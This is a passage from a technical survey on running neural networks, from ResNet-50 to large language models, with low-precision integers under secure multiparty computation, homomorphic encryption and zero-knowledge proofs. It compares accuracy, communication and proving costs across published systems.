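Below 8 bits, the owner usually has to retrain the network. Quantisation-aware training keeps a precise copy of every weight but uses the rounded weights to compute the network's output. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, because a small change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so ordinary training would not adjust the weights. The usual solution is to treat the slope as 1 and apply the resulting correction to the precise copy.

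Suppose the step is 0.1 and the precise weight is 0.26, which rounds to 0.3. If training lowers the precise weight by 0.02, to 0.24, it rounds to 0.2 instead. Smaller corrections leave the rounded weight unchanged at first, but they add up in the precise copy until it crosses the boundary at 0.25. The other weights adapt to the rounding errors that remain.

Retraining cannot always recover the accuracy lost to quantisation. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *PrivQuant* on ResNet-32, a small network, using CIFAR-100, a set of thumbnail images in 100 classes.

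| Weights | Activations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Floating point | Floating point | 68.68% |
| 2 bits | Floating point | 66.89% |
| Floating point | 2 bits | 45.30% |
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 43.18% |

Accuracy fell by less than two points with two-bit weights and by more than 23 with two-bit activations. One likely reason is that training can adjust the weights to suit the coarse steps, but the activations also depend on images the network has never seen.

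In these tests the shortcut values had as few bits as the other activations, which caused much of the accuracy loss. With 4-bit weights and 3-bit activations, widening the shortcuts from 3 bits to 8 raised accuracy from 66.29% to 68.10%, within 0.6 percentage points of the floating-point baseline. Communication grew by only 7%, because the convolutions still received 3-bit inputs. Widening the shortcuts from 8 bits to 16 added only 0.01 points.

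Zeng and colleagues adopted the same design, with 8-bit shortcuts, 6-bit activations and even narrower weights. Their Winograd convolutions transform the weights, which produces a few very large ones. Widening every weight to fit these would require more communication, so they change the value of the top bit instead. The bits of an unsigned 4-bit number normally count 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the top bit counts 16, the largest number rises from 15 to 23, but the numbers from 8 to 15 can no longer be represented. The protocol already processes each bit separately, so the change requires no extra messages.

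On CIFAR-10, a retrained ResNet-20 reached 92.57%, compared with 80.63% for a post-training method for Winograd networks. This twelve-point gap is probably larger than it would be for ordinary convolutions, because the Winograd transformation makes rounding harder. Four other methods in the same comparison scored between 90.25% and 92.29%.

### Changing widths inside a protocol

Sums still need many bits when the inputs have few, so a protocol must keep changing the width of its numbers to benefit from narrow inputs. *SIRNN* (Rathee, Rathee and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the inputs have 16 bits, their squares need 32, and an intermediate result in a later exponential needs 64. A system that used one width throughout would have to store even the inputs in 64 bits.

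The two-party protocols convert numbers between rings of different sizes. Extending an m-bit number to a larger ring takes roughly 128 · (m + 1) bits of communication, about a sixth of what a garbled circuit would need.

Exact truncation by f bits takes less communication if the result can stay in a ring modulo 2^(ℓ−f), where a wrap-around makes no difference. The servers then need to compute only the carry from the lowest f bits, which requires sending about 128 · (f + 1) bits.

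Zeng and colleagues use this to merge neighbouring conversions. Suppose a 20-bit number must lose 10 bits and then move to a 24-bit ring. An ordinary truncation takes about 128 × 23 bits and the extension 128 × 21, or 5,632 in total. The servers can instead truncate into a 10-bit ring and extend the result to 24 bits. Each step then takes 128 × 11 bits, for a total of 2,816.

Rathee and colleagues tested networks that use a mix of 8-, 16- and 32-bit numbers to recognise speech commands, analyse sensor data or find heads in photographs. The secure versions were at least as accurate as the fixed-point models they started from. That comparison does not include any accuracy lost when the owner converted the models from floating point.

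Using fewer bits per number did not by itself help with ResNet-50. Xu and colleagues compared four two-party systems over a 200 Mbit/s connection with a 13-millisecond round-trip delay.

| System | Width of weights and activations | Communication | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CrypTFlow2* | 37 bits | 377.5 GB | 16,530 s |
| Rathee and colleagues | 16 bits | 484.8 GB | 22,153 s |
| COINN | Varies by layer | 122.0 GB | 5,161 s |
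| Xu and colleagues | Narrow weights, 6-bit activations | 38.1 GB | 2,088 s |

The 16-bit system sent more data than the 37-bit one because the conversions added more communication than the narrower multiplications saved. Adding the shortcut was especially wasteful because both branches changed width and scale. Xu and colleagues convert only the shortcut, which reduced communication for one early ResNet-50 block from 606 MB to 66 MB.

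The choice of bit widths reduced communication even more than the new protocols did. With the older protocols, it cut communication for ResNet-50 by a factor of 6.6, and the new protocols then roughly halved what was left. The best widths differ between layers. Early in the network, 4-bit weights with 2-bit activations need less communication than 2-bit weights with 4-bit activations, while late in the network they need more. This is probably because the early layers have many activations and few weights. A search program therefore chooses each layer's widths by balancing its sensitivity to rounding against its actual communication. On ResNet-32, this gave 2.4 points more accuracy than uniform widths for the same 1.1 GB of communication.

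COINN also chooses a bit width for each layer, but it lost 3.5% accuracy on ResNet-50 in Xu and colleagues' experiments. They attribute the loss to errors in truncation and width conversion, since an error of one unit is larger relative to the range of a number with few bits. The explanation is plausible, although Xu and colleagues have a competing method.

Xu and colleagues report higher accuracy than the 37-bit system. Part of the difference probably comes from their training method, because rounding a network does not normally improve its accuracy. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 with AutoAugment, CutMix and Mixup, which alter and blend the training images and often improve floating-point networks as well.

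A more basic reservation about these savings is that the hybrid system Cheetah needs less than 2.3 GB and 2.5 minutes for ResNet-50, without retraining, whereas sending 38.1 GB at 200 Mbit/s takes 25 minutes by itself. Zeng and colleagues defend oblivious transfer by arguing that homomorphic encryption requires a powerful client. In their own test on ResNet-32, their system sent 0.525 GB, not much less than the 0.681 GB of *CrypTFlow2* with homomorphic encryption, but it was almost five times as fast on a local network. Narrow numbers therefore make the most sense for weak clients with fast connections.

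### Ternary weights

A ternary weight is −1, 0 or 1. *QUOTIENT* (Agrawal, Kusner and colleagues, 2019) combines ternary weights with 8-bit activations in a two-party system that can train and run a network. The system splits the weights into two lists of bits, one marking the positions of the 1s and the other the positions of the −1s. For the weights (1, 0, −1), the lists are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The dot product is the sum of the activations marked in the first list minus the sum of those marked in the second.

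Multiplying an activation by a hidden bit means choosing between the activation and 0, which is what oblivious transfer does. Each ternary weight therefore needs two such choices. The servers can do all the additions on their own shares.

| Dataset | Floating point | Ternary weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.48% | 99.38% |
| MotionSense (phone sensors) | 95.65% | 93.48% |
| Thyroid disease | 98.30% | 97.03% |
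| Breast cancer images | 80.00% | 79.21% |
| German credit | 80.50% | 79.50% |

The losses range from 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points, but the smaller test sets make some of them uncertain. German credit has 200 test cases, so one percentage point is two cases. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the floating-point networks used batch normalisation, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and softmax, and the ternary versions did not. All five tasks are much easier than ImageNet.

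### Binary networks in garbled circuits

In a binary network, every weight and almost every activation is either −1 or 1. The product of two such numbers is 1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, so a dot product of N terms with p agreements is 2p − N. For example, (1, −1, 1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, 1, 1, −1) agree in four of five positions, so their dot product is 8 − 5 = 3. The network passes only the sign of this result to the next layer.

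*XONN* (Riazi, Samragh and colleagues, 2019) runs such networks in garbled circuits. One party writes the computation as a circuit of logic gates and replaces the 0 and 1 on every wire with random labels. For each combination of inputs to a gate, it encrypts the matching output label under the input labels. The other party receives one label per input wire and can decrypt exactly one output label at each gate, without learning which bit it stands for. The number of communication rounds does not depend on the number of layers, which helps when the connection is slow.

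In a binary network, multiplying two values means testing whether two bits agree. Gates that do this need no encrypted table, so the multiplications require no communication. Counting the agreements takes roughly one ordinary gate per term, at 32 bytes per gate in common implementations. By this estimate, the four billion products in a binary ResNet-50 would still require about 128 GB of communication.

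To regain accuracy, Riazi and colleagues widen the layers, retrain, and then remove the channels that contribute least. On three MNIST networks, widening by factors of 1.75 to 4 brought the accuracy of the binary versions to within 0.4 points of that of ordinary ones. Before any channels are removed, the running time of larger networks grows almost with the square of the widening factor, because widening multiplies both the inputs and the outputs of a layer.

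On CIFAR-10, a binary network three times the original width reached 81.85% accuracy, compared with 81.61% for the ordinary network that earlier secure systems had used. The binary network took 5.79 seconds and sent 2.6 GB. Gazelle, a hybrid system that uses homomorphic encryption, took 15.48 seconds but sent only 1.2 GB. Riazi and colleagues raised Gazelle's time from the published 12.9 seconds to account for a security measure missing from its implementation.

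However, 81.61% is a fairly low accuracy to match. Zeng and colleagues' low-precision ResNet-20 is almost eleven points more accurate on the same dataset and sends a seventh of the data, although it took 13.8 seconds on different hardware. In *On the Application of Binary Neural Networks in Oblivious Inference*, Samragh, Hussain and colleagues (2021) later made binary inference 2 to 11 times as fast as XONN, with higher accuracy. Their training method also produces several trade-offs between speed and accuracy in one run, so the owner does not have to train a separate network for each.

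### Table lookups on encrypted numbers

TFHE is a form of fully homomorphic encryption for small integers. Each ciphertext encrypts a message of only a few bits, and the server can add ciphertexts and multiply them by known integers. When bootstrapping clears the accumulated noise, it also replaces the message with an entry from a table. One lookup can therefore apply ReLU, rescale the result and clamp it, without a polynomial approximation.

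The server stores the table in the coefficients of a polynomial. The encrypted message determines how far the polynomial rotates, and the entry that ends up in the first coefficient is the result. Because noise makes the rotation slightly inexact, each entry has to fill a run of neighbouring coefficients.

A polynomial with 2,048 coefficients can hold a table for 4-bit messages with 128 copies of each entry. For 8-bit messages, only 8 copies would fit, and even moderate noise would make the lookup return the wrong entry. Keeping 128 copies would take 32,768 coefficients. Each additional bit doubles the size of the polynomial and somewhat more than doubles the lookup time.

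The size of the sums is the main obstacle for large networks. Even with binary weights and activations, ResNet-50's longest dot product can range from −4,608 to 4,608, which needs 14 bits. A binary network can work with less precision because it uses only the sum's sign, so noise changes the result only when the sum is close to zero. If the server knows the weights, as in the early systems that Dalskov and colleagues discuss, a binary dot product needs only additions and subtractions.

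One of those systems, TAPAS, classified MNIST digits with 98.6% accuracy in 147 seconds, according to Riazi and colleagues. Their garbled circuits took 0.15 seconds and reached 99.0%, but needed 32 MB of messages and required the client to take part in the computation. Networks with polynomial activations, such as *Pacifo*'s ResNet-20, have since handled harder tasks under fully homomorphic encryption.

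### Whether to retrain

Kumar and colleagues object to methods that depend on retraining, because a model's owner may lack the training data or the computing power. Computing power is the smaller problem for a network like ResNet-50. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-bit version for 30 passes over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, about a third of the usual 90 passes for training from scratch, and the owner has to do this only once. Comparing retrained versions at several bit widths would take more work.

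A lack of training data is harder to overcome. Someone who downloads a medical classifier may have no right to see the scans it was trained on, and fine-tuning on a small or different collection could damage the model in ways that a test on similar images would not reveal. Even with the original data, retraining produces a new model, so a hospital that had validated the old one would have to repeat at least part of that work.

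Based on the measurements, the owner of a pretrained ResNet-50 has little reason to take these risks. Post-training quantisation to 8 bits loses only about a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, and protocols with three semi-honest servers gain almost nothing from narrower numbers. Hybrid two-party systems need far less communication at full precision than systems that use retrained low-bit networks. Retraining is easier to justify when each extra bit adds work to the protocol, as in garbled circuits and TFHE, or when the owner is training a new network anyway.

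Several organisations that cannot share their data could in principle train a network together under MPC. Keller and Sun trained a network with two convolutions and two fully connected layers this way on MNIST. It reached 99.2% accuracy in 3.5 hours, within 0.2 points of the same network trained in the clear. But MNIST consists of 60,000 small greyscale images, and fine-tuning ResNet-50 as Xu and colleagues did would mean processing 38 million colour photographs in a much larger network.

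## Language models

Large language models such as Llama and Qwen are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens. Most of their arithmetic consists of matrix multiplications, as in ResNet-50, but they are harder to convert to integers for two reasons. A few of their activations are far larger than the rest, so a quantisation range wide enough to include them leaves very few integer levels for the others. They also use exponentials, divisions and square roots, which integer arithmetic can only approximate, instead of ReLU, which a protocol can compute exactly.

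### Inside a transformer

A transformer represents each token as a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of similar blocks. In each block, attention computes a weighted average of information from other tokens for each token. To get the weights, the network compares the token with each of the others by a dot product, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Each vector then passes through two large weight matrices with GeLU between them. GeLU is a smooth version of ReLU, defined as x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Llama and Qwen use a similar function, SiLU.

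Each block also normalises its vectors. RMSNorm, the version in Llama and Qwen, turns each entry xᵢ into

γᵢ·xᵢ / √(mean of the squared entries + ε),

where γᵢ is a learned factor and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. LayerNorm, in older models such as BERT and GPT-2, also subtracts the mean. ResNet-50's batch normalisation disappears into the weights because its mean and standard deviation are constants. Here they depend on the input, so the protocol needs an inverse square root of a secret number for every token. Softmax can't be skipped either, because it occurs inside every block and not only at the end.

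*NanoZK* (2026), which presents a proof system for language models, notes that arithmetic circuits cannot directly express softmax, GeLU or LayerNorm. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*. They explain that non-linear functions dominate the running time of private inference, whereas matrix multiplications dominate that of ordinary inference. They classify seven of the systems as computing the original model exactly, forty as using approximations, and fourteen as changing the model's architecture.

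### Activations need more bits than weights

Suppose one activation in an array is 100 and most of the others are below 1. Symmetric 8-bit quantisation then has a step of 100/127, or about 0.79, so every activation smaller than 0.39 in magnitude becomes 0. The step falls to about 0.05 with 12 bits and 0.003 with 16. The large values often sit in a few channels, but giving each input channel its own scale does not work in a protocol, because these scales cannot be factored out of the dot product.

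Yoon and colleagues measured the effect on nine language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen3-30B-A3B. They rounded each array to integers, converted it back to floating point and continued on a graphics processor, because running the models inside a proof would have taken far too long. They set the activation ranges from eight passages of 512 tokens. They kept embeddings and residual paths at 24 bits throughout, so "8-bit" describes only part of the network.

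Their main measure is perplexity. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, …, p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. If quantisation multiplies a model's perplexity by 1.2, the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) falls by a sixth. If it multiplies perplexity by 10, that probability falls by nine tenths.

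With 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the ratio stayed below about 1.2. With 16-bit weights and 8-bit activations, it exceeded 10 for most models, and most needed 12 or 14 activation bits to bring it close to 1. Sensitivity did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

A further experiment suggests that large activations are the cause. The next table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, when weights and activations have the same number of bits and the non-linear functions are exact.

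| Model | 12 bits, fixed scales | 12 bits, new activation scale for each token | 16 bits, fixed scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 15.33 | 15.30 | 15.31 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 9.05 | 7.91 | 7.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.63 | 7.40 | 7.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.30 | 5.96 | 5.97 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.52 | 5.10 | 5.11 |

With a new scale for each token, 12 bits were as good as 16. A few tokens with very large activations probably determine the fixed range, which forces coarse steps on all the others. The new scales are both finer and adapted to the input, so the experiment cannot show which matters more.

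A proof system cannot easily use a new scale for each token, so adding bits is simpler. Before the input arrives, the provider and the customer must agree on the equations and lookup tables for rounding and checking activations. For each new scale, the provider would also have to prove that it came from the largest activation. Otherwise, a dishonest provider could choose a scale so coarse that it rounded the activations to zero.

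At 16 bits, the kind of scale hardly matters. Powers of two, ratios of small integers and unrestricted scales all gave perplexities within about 1.2% of the original. Smaller differences mean little because the simulation itself introduces errors. In nine matrix multiplications from GPT-2 Small, 16-bit quantisation changed the results by 0.07%, while running the simulation in 16-bit floating point added about 0.17%. At 8 bits, quantisation alone changed the results by 68%.

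### A table that turned most inputs into zero

The usual way to prove an exponential or an inverse square root is to look it up in a table. Yoon and colleagues divided the expected range of inputs into equal steps and stored one output per step, so a 16-bit table has 65,536 entries. Each input takes the output of the nearest entry, and an input outside the range takes the output at the nearer end. They built these tables for GeLU or SiLU, for the exponential and the reciprocal in softmax, and for the inverse square root in normalisation.

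Tables with 8-bit inputs multiplied perplexity by more than 300 in every model. With 16-bit tables, the three GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-3B lost almost no accuracy, but the larger models failed. The ratios in the next table compare each model with a version that had the same 16-bit weights and activations but exact non-linear functions.

| Model | All tables 16-bit | RMSNorm tables 24-bit, others 16-bit |
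|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,127 | 1.0002 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,497 | 0.9987 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.5 | 0.9997 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 131 | 1.0014 |

A ratio of 1,497 takes Qwen2.5-7B from a perplexity of about 7 to about 11,000, at which point its output is useless.

The cause was the inverse square root. At one RMSNorm in Qwen2.5-7B, its input, the mean of the squared activations, ranged from 0 to 65,461 in the calibration texts. A table with 65,536 entries spread over that range has a spacing of about 1. Most inputs were much smaller than 1, and 66% were nearest to the entry for 0.

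An input of 0.3 has an inverse square root of 1.83, but the nearest entry is the one for 0, where the function would be infinite without ε. With a typical ε of one millionth, that entry would be 1,000, making the normalised vector more than 500 times too large. The following layers would then receive numbers far outside their calibrated ranges.

A 24-bit table has 16.8 million entries, spaced 0.0039 apart. The input 0.3 is then rounded to 0.3004, and the result is off by less than 0.1%. None of the sampled inputs were rounded to 0 any more.

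The range is so wide because the activations are squared. The vectors in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 entries, and a single activation of about 15,300 is enough to produce a mean square of 65,461. Equal steps suit the inverse square root badly, because it changes fastest near 0 and hardly at all at the far end of the range, where most of the table lies.

For the Llama model and the two Qwen2.5 models, the RMSNorm tables alone caused nearly all the loss of accuracy. By contrast, the 16-bit RMSNorm tables in Qwen3-30B-A3B raised perplexity by only 4% when everything else was exact, but by a factor of 131 in combination with the other tables. Testing one function at a time would have missed this. Earlier tests of proof systems for language models could not have revealed the problem either if they used only GPT-2.

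The simulation still used floating point for the dot products and weighted averages in attention, the encoding of token positions, sums such as the mean square, and the step in Qwen3 that selects which parts of the network to use. Attention multiplies activations by other activations, which are the numbers most sensitive to rounding, so a complete integer version could lose more accuracy than these ratios suggest. Perplexity can also hide changes in individual predictions. At 12 bits, with the 24-bit RMSNorm tables in place, Llama-3.1-8B's five most likely tokens overlapped with the original's by only 65%, compared with 96% at 16 bits.

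### What extra precision costs in a proof

To measure proving time, Yoon and colleagues modified DeepProve, a system that Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) built for language models. A proof for GPT-2 Small on a 16-token input took 103 to 109 seconds at every combination of widths from 8 to 16 bits. The number of equations and lookups stays the same as long as no sum exceeds the field, and a field element takes the same space whether it holds an 8-bit or a 16-bit number.

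This changes if fewer bits allow the provider to use a smaller field. Qwen2.5-14B has dot products of 5,120 terms. With signed 8-bit numbers, their sums fit into a 31-bit field such as BabyBear. With 8-bit weights and 12-bit activations, they can slightly exceed it in the worst case, and with 16 bits for both they need about 44 bits. Each number would then occupy several field elements, which would take much longer to prove.

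The size of the lookup tables matters more. The next table shows the effect of resizing the GeLU and exponential lookup tables in GPT-2 Small together.

| Input width of the tables | Total proving time | Time for the table proof |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 104.8 s | 0.5 s |
| 12 bits | 103.3 s | 0.6 s |
| 16 bits | 102.7 s | 1.3 s |
| 24 bits | 265.5 s | 103.8 s |

The work for a lookup argument grows with both the number of lookups and the number of table entries. The network made about 823,000 of these lookups at every setting. Up to 16 bits, the tables are small by comparison, so shrinking them saves almost no proving time. At 24 bits, each table has twenty times as many entries as there are lookups, and total proving time rises 2.6-fold.

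The 2.6-fold increase is not an estimate of the RMSNorm repair's overhead, because GPT-2 has no RMSNorm and the test enlarged different tables. Each RMSNorm step needs only one lookup per token, so nearly all the work would come from the tables. Qwen2.5-7B normalises each token 57 times. If each step needed its own 24-bit table, the tables would take up about 3.8 GB at 4 bytes per entry.

### Checking a root instead of looking it up

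Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, avoid tables for square roots and divisions. The provider supplies the result and proves that it is correct. To show that y is the square root of x, rounded to the nearest integer, it is enough to prove

(2y − 1)² ≤ 4x ≤ (2y + 1)² − 1.

For x = 75 and y = 9 this reads 289 ≤ 300 ≤ 360, which is true. For y = 8 the upper limit is 288, so the proof would fail. A similar pair of inequalities covers division.

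These inequalities are range checks, which can handle very large numbers because the provider can look up a number in pieces. An inverse square root table cannot be split this way, because the inverse square root of a number cannot be calculated from those of its pieces. Qu and colleagues still use a table for the exponential, and replace GeLU with ReLU and a polynomial correction.

Qu and colleagues also round less often. Computing a standard deviation normally takes three roundings, for the mean, the variance and the square root. They substitute the formulas into one another and round only the final result, which requires fewer range checks and never increases the rounding error. In attention, this removes nearly 30% of the roundings. Their system proves a GPT-2 inference in under 25 seconds, and the proof is 101 KB.

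This method would avoid the failure of the inverse square root table, but large activations would still cause rounding errors in small ones. If a 16-bit scale has to cover a value of 15,300, its step is 0.47, so an activation of 0.2 is rounded to 0 before the normalisation begins.

Gailly and colleagues describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token. DeepProve proves complete outputs by certifying the finished sequence of tokens instead of repeating the whole generation process inside the proof. Gailly and colleagues report 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, with verification in 1 to 3.7 seconds and no significant loss of accuracy. The modified version that Yoon and colleagues ran proved only about nine tokens per minute on 16-token inputs. Short inputs explain part of the gap, since going from 4 to 32 tokens increased their proving time only from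 73 to 126 seconds.

### Two precisions under secret sharing

Multiparty protocols can also use either one width throughout or a wider one only where the network needs it. *Ditto* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses fixed point with 8 fractional bits in a 32-bit ring for the matrix multiplications, and 18 fractional bits in a 64-bit ring for normalisation and for the exponential and division in softmax. Three semi-honest servers run the protocol.

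They considered ordinary 8-bit quantisation but rejected it because, for one matrix multiplication from BERT, multiplying by a scale and clipping the result added more communication than the narrower numbers saved. Clamping caused the same problem in Dalskov and colleagues' MobileNets. Fixed point with a power-of-two scale needs no clipping, and a 32-bit ring still leaves room for sums up to 32,768 before truncation.

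The servers can move shares from the large ring to the small one without exchanging messages. Each server shifts its shares ten places to the right and keeps the lowest 32 bits. If the shares wrapped around, the shift adds an error that is a multiple of 2^54. This error vanishes in the smaller ring, so only errors of a unit or two remain. Moving back takes 160 bits of messages in three rounds, because the servers must compute whether the shares wrapped around.

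To recover accuracy, Wu, Fang and colleagues train the quantised model to imitate the original's output at every layer. The table shows the results of this training both with GeLU and with a quadratic in its place.

| Model and task | Baseline | Two precisions | Two precisions, quadratic GeLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, QNLI | 91.62% | 91.74% | 91.78% |
| BERT-base, RTE | 68.59% | 67.87% | 67.82% |
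| BERT-base, CoLA | 57.06 | 54.17 | 54.52 |
| BERT-large, CoLA | 63.09 | 56.25 | 56.45 |
| GPT-2 base, perplexity | 12.25 | 12.99 | 13.78 |
| GPT-2 medium, perplexity | 10.60 | 10.61 | 11.35 |

In QNLI and RTE, the model judges whether one text answers or implies another. RTE has only 277 validation examples, so its loss in the third column amounts to two examples. The loss is much clearer on CoLA, where the model judges whether sentences are grammatical and its answers are scored by correlation. Wu, Fang and colleagues attribute this loss to unstable retraining on a small dataset. The evidence partly supports this, because MPCFormer, an earlier system that also retrains but uses uniform precision, scored 54.47 and 57.53 on the two CoLA tests. PUMA, which approximates GeLU more closely, scored 56.96 and 62.60.

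Using the two precisions alone made BERT 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as using 64 bits throughout in the same software. Adding the quadratic raised this to 1.7 to 2.1 times. Approximating softmax more crudely reduced accuracy more, from 91.78% to 87.71% for BERT-base on QNLI.

These settings might not suit a larger model. The largest mean square in Qwen2.5-7B's calibration corresponds to a sum of squares of about 235 million. With 18 fractional bits, a 64-bit ring can hold sums only up to 134 million before truncation, so a protocol that added up the squares and truncated once at the end would overflow.

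### BERT with four-bit activations

A model can use much narrower numbers if its owner retrains it and accepts a larger loss of accuracy. *Privacy-Preserving Inference for Quantized BERT Models* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1-bit weights and 4-bit activations. Average accuracy on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, fell from 87.2 to 82.9. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 91.3%, but on RTE it fell from 72.2% to 58.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

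A lookup table for a four-bit input needs only 16 entries. The model owner rotates the table by a secret random distance and splits it into secret shares for two other servers. Suppose the secret input is 5 and the distance is 9. The servers use their shares to subtract the distance from the input and reveal the result, −4, which wraps to 12. Each server then takes entry 12 from its share of the rotated table, which gives it a share of entry 5 in the original table. The revealed number is random, so neither server learns the input. The table's contents also stay hidden, so the owner can build secret scales into it.

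The group's earlier system from 2025 used tables for everything, including multiplication. A table that maps two inputs directly to their rescaled product needs no truncation, because it never produces the extra bits. But each multiplication took 256 bits of communication in advance, or almost 200,000 bits for one of BERT's dot products of 768 terms. The newer protocol multiplies with three-server secret sharing, where a dot product takes one short message however many terms it has, and uses tables only for the non-linear functions and for widening numbers. On a slow network, it is about eight times as fast as the earlier system.

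Rescaling uses a scale that puts the answer in the top four bits of a 16-bit number. If the factor M is 0.03, the owner multiplies the weights by 0.03 × 4,096, which rounds to 123. A dot product of 150 then becomes 18,450, whose top four bits represent 4, while the exact result is 4.5. Each server drops the other twelve bits from its own share, which can lose a carry and lower the result by one unit, a large error when there are only 16 possible values.

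Lu and colleagues also leave out clipping, arguing that values beyond the limit do not affect the result. That can be true only if such values are rare. In the same example, a dot product of 300 becomes 36,900, whose top four bits are 1001, or −7 as a signed number. Clipping would have given 7.

For softmax, the servers subtract the largest score from all the others, so that every exponential is at most 1. They then look up each exponential as a four-bit value in one table and do the division with a second table of 256 entries. Exponentials below 1/16 become 0. The weights of those tokens would round to 0 anyway, but their exponentials are also missing from the total used in the division, so the remaining tokens can receive too much weight. For example, fifty tokens at 0.05 each would have added 2.5 to the total.

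### Newer systems and larger models

Hybrid systems often compute the functions from additions and multiplications instead of using tables. In *FESC*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) use polynomials for SiLU and Newton's method for the inverse square root in RMSNorm. Newton's method starts from a guess y and repeatedly replaces it with y(3 − x·y²)/2. For x = 0.3 and a first guess of 1.5, the next two values are 1.74 and 1.82, close to the answer of 1.83.

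A wide range of inputs is a problem here too. The method fails if the first guess is too large, so a single guess for all inputs has to suit the largest input. A guess of 0.0039, which is right for x = 65,461, grows by a factor of only about 1.5 per step when x is 0.3 and needs more than fifteen steps to reach the answer. The owner can fine-tune the model to tolerate the approximations, as Zhu and colleagues do. Their system runs Mamba-2, a language model that replaces attention with a running summary of the text. The system processes 2,048 tokens in 77 minutes on one graphics processor, and they report accuracy close to that of the original model.

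Das and colleagues found that most evaluations of private systems used small models, about the size of BERT. The largest model they found had 13 billion parameters, a record that had stood since 2024. In tests by Yoon and colleagues, the worst failures appeared in models with 7 billion parameters or more, so good results on BERT or GPT-2 are weak evidence that the same number format will work for a current model.

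*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) has since introduced a protocol that scales further, to Llama 2-70B. The client needs 179 MB of storage instead of the 140 GB required to run the model locally. The task is easier than in systems that must also protect the model, because the weights are public.

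## Measuring accuracy loss against the floating-point model

Converting a model to integers and running it under a secure protocol can each reduce its accuracy. These losses are often so small that the choice of test images affects the measured accuracy more than either does, so comparisons with the original floating-point model need care.

### Three runs on the same images

A sound comparison has three runs: the original model in floating point, the quantised model in integer arithmetic without cryptography, and the quantised model under the real protocol. Any accuracy lost between the first and second runs comes from rounding, clipping or overflow, and any further loss in the third comes from the protocol, for instance from probabilistic truncation.

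The speech classifier of Bittner and colleagues shows why the middle run matters. Truncation caused more than three quarters of its accuracy loss. If its owner had measured accuracy only in floating point and under probabilistic truncation, they might have blamed 8-bit rounding and added bits to the weights.

All three runs need the same weights, images and preprocessing. Changing how photographs are resized can shift ResNet-50's accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point, as much as quantisation does. Labels also need checking, because the TensorFlow ResNet-50 that Kumar and colleagues converted has an added background class, giving it 1,001 outputs instead of 1,000. A converter may reorganise the network if the results stay the same. Kumar and colleagues' converter applies max pooling before ReLU instead of after it, which gives identical numbers with fewer comparisons.

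If the protocol truncates exactly, the third run must match the second bit for bit, so a few images are enough to check the implementation. *SecONNds* includes a bit-exact variant, but its standard version allows one-unit errors. If truncation is probabilistic, the owner can run all the servers' arithmetic on one machine, using real random shares but no network. This produces the same kinds of errors as the networked protocol in less time.

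For large models, even the second run is difficult, because graphics processors lack fast routines for unusual widths such as 12 bits. Yoon and colleagues therefore simulated it in floating point, and checked this shortcut by calculating two relative errors for matrix multiplications from GPT-2 Small:

quantisation error = ‖Y_int − Y_float‖ / ‖Y_float‖

simulation error = ‖Y_sim − Y_int‖ / ‖Y_int‖

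Here Y_float is the original result, Y_int the exact integer result and Y_sim the simulated one. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. In 16-bit floating point, the simulation error was larger than the error from 16-bit quantisation. In 32-bit floating point it was below 0.0001%, and with power-of-two scales it was zero at 8 and 12 bits. Simulations meant to measure very small losses should therefore use 32-bit floating point.

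Few published studies include all three runs.

| Study and network | Floating point | Integers in the clear | Secure execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bittner and colleagues, speech classifier | 72.11% | 70.32% | 64.38% |
| Kumar and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 76.47% | 76.45% | timed |
| Chen and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 76.456% | 76.038% | timed |
| Harth-Kitzerow and Carle, VGG-16 | 82.81% | no separate run | 82.81% |

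Harth-Kitzerow and Carle did not need the middle run because they also tested exact truncation, which gives the same results as plaintext integer arithmetic. For the two ResNet-50 studies, the third column is inferred from how long the secure runs would have taken.

### How the ResNet-50 figures came about

The accuracy figures of Kumar and colleagues are the best-known evidence that a large pretrained network survives conversion to fixed point.

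| Network | Top-1, floating point | Top-1, fixed point | Top-5, floating point | Top-5, fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.47% | 76.45% | 93.21% | 93.23% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.25% | 74.33% | 91.88% | 91.90% |

Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose true label is among the model's first five guesses. The paper's introduction describes the fixed-point ResNet-50 figures as the accuracy of predictions "running securely", but the paper does not state how many images were tested or whether the protocol was running when accuracy was measured. Alvarez-Valle and colleagues repeat the table, also without an image count.

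The accuracies of 76.47% and 76.45% must have been measured on at least 3,334 images. They are rounded to two decimals, so the unrounded values differ by at most 0.03 percentage points, and a single image can account for no more than that. The calculations below assume ImageNet's full validation set of 50,000 images, which is the usual choice.

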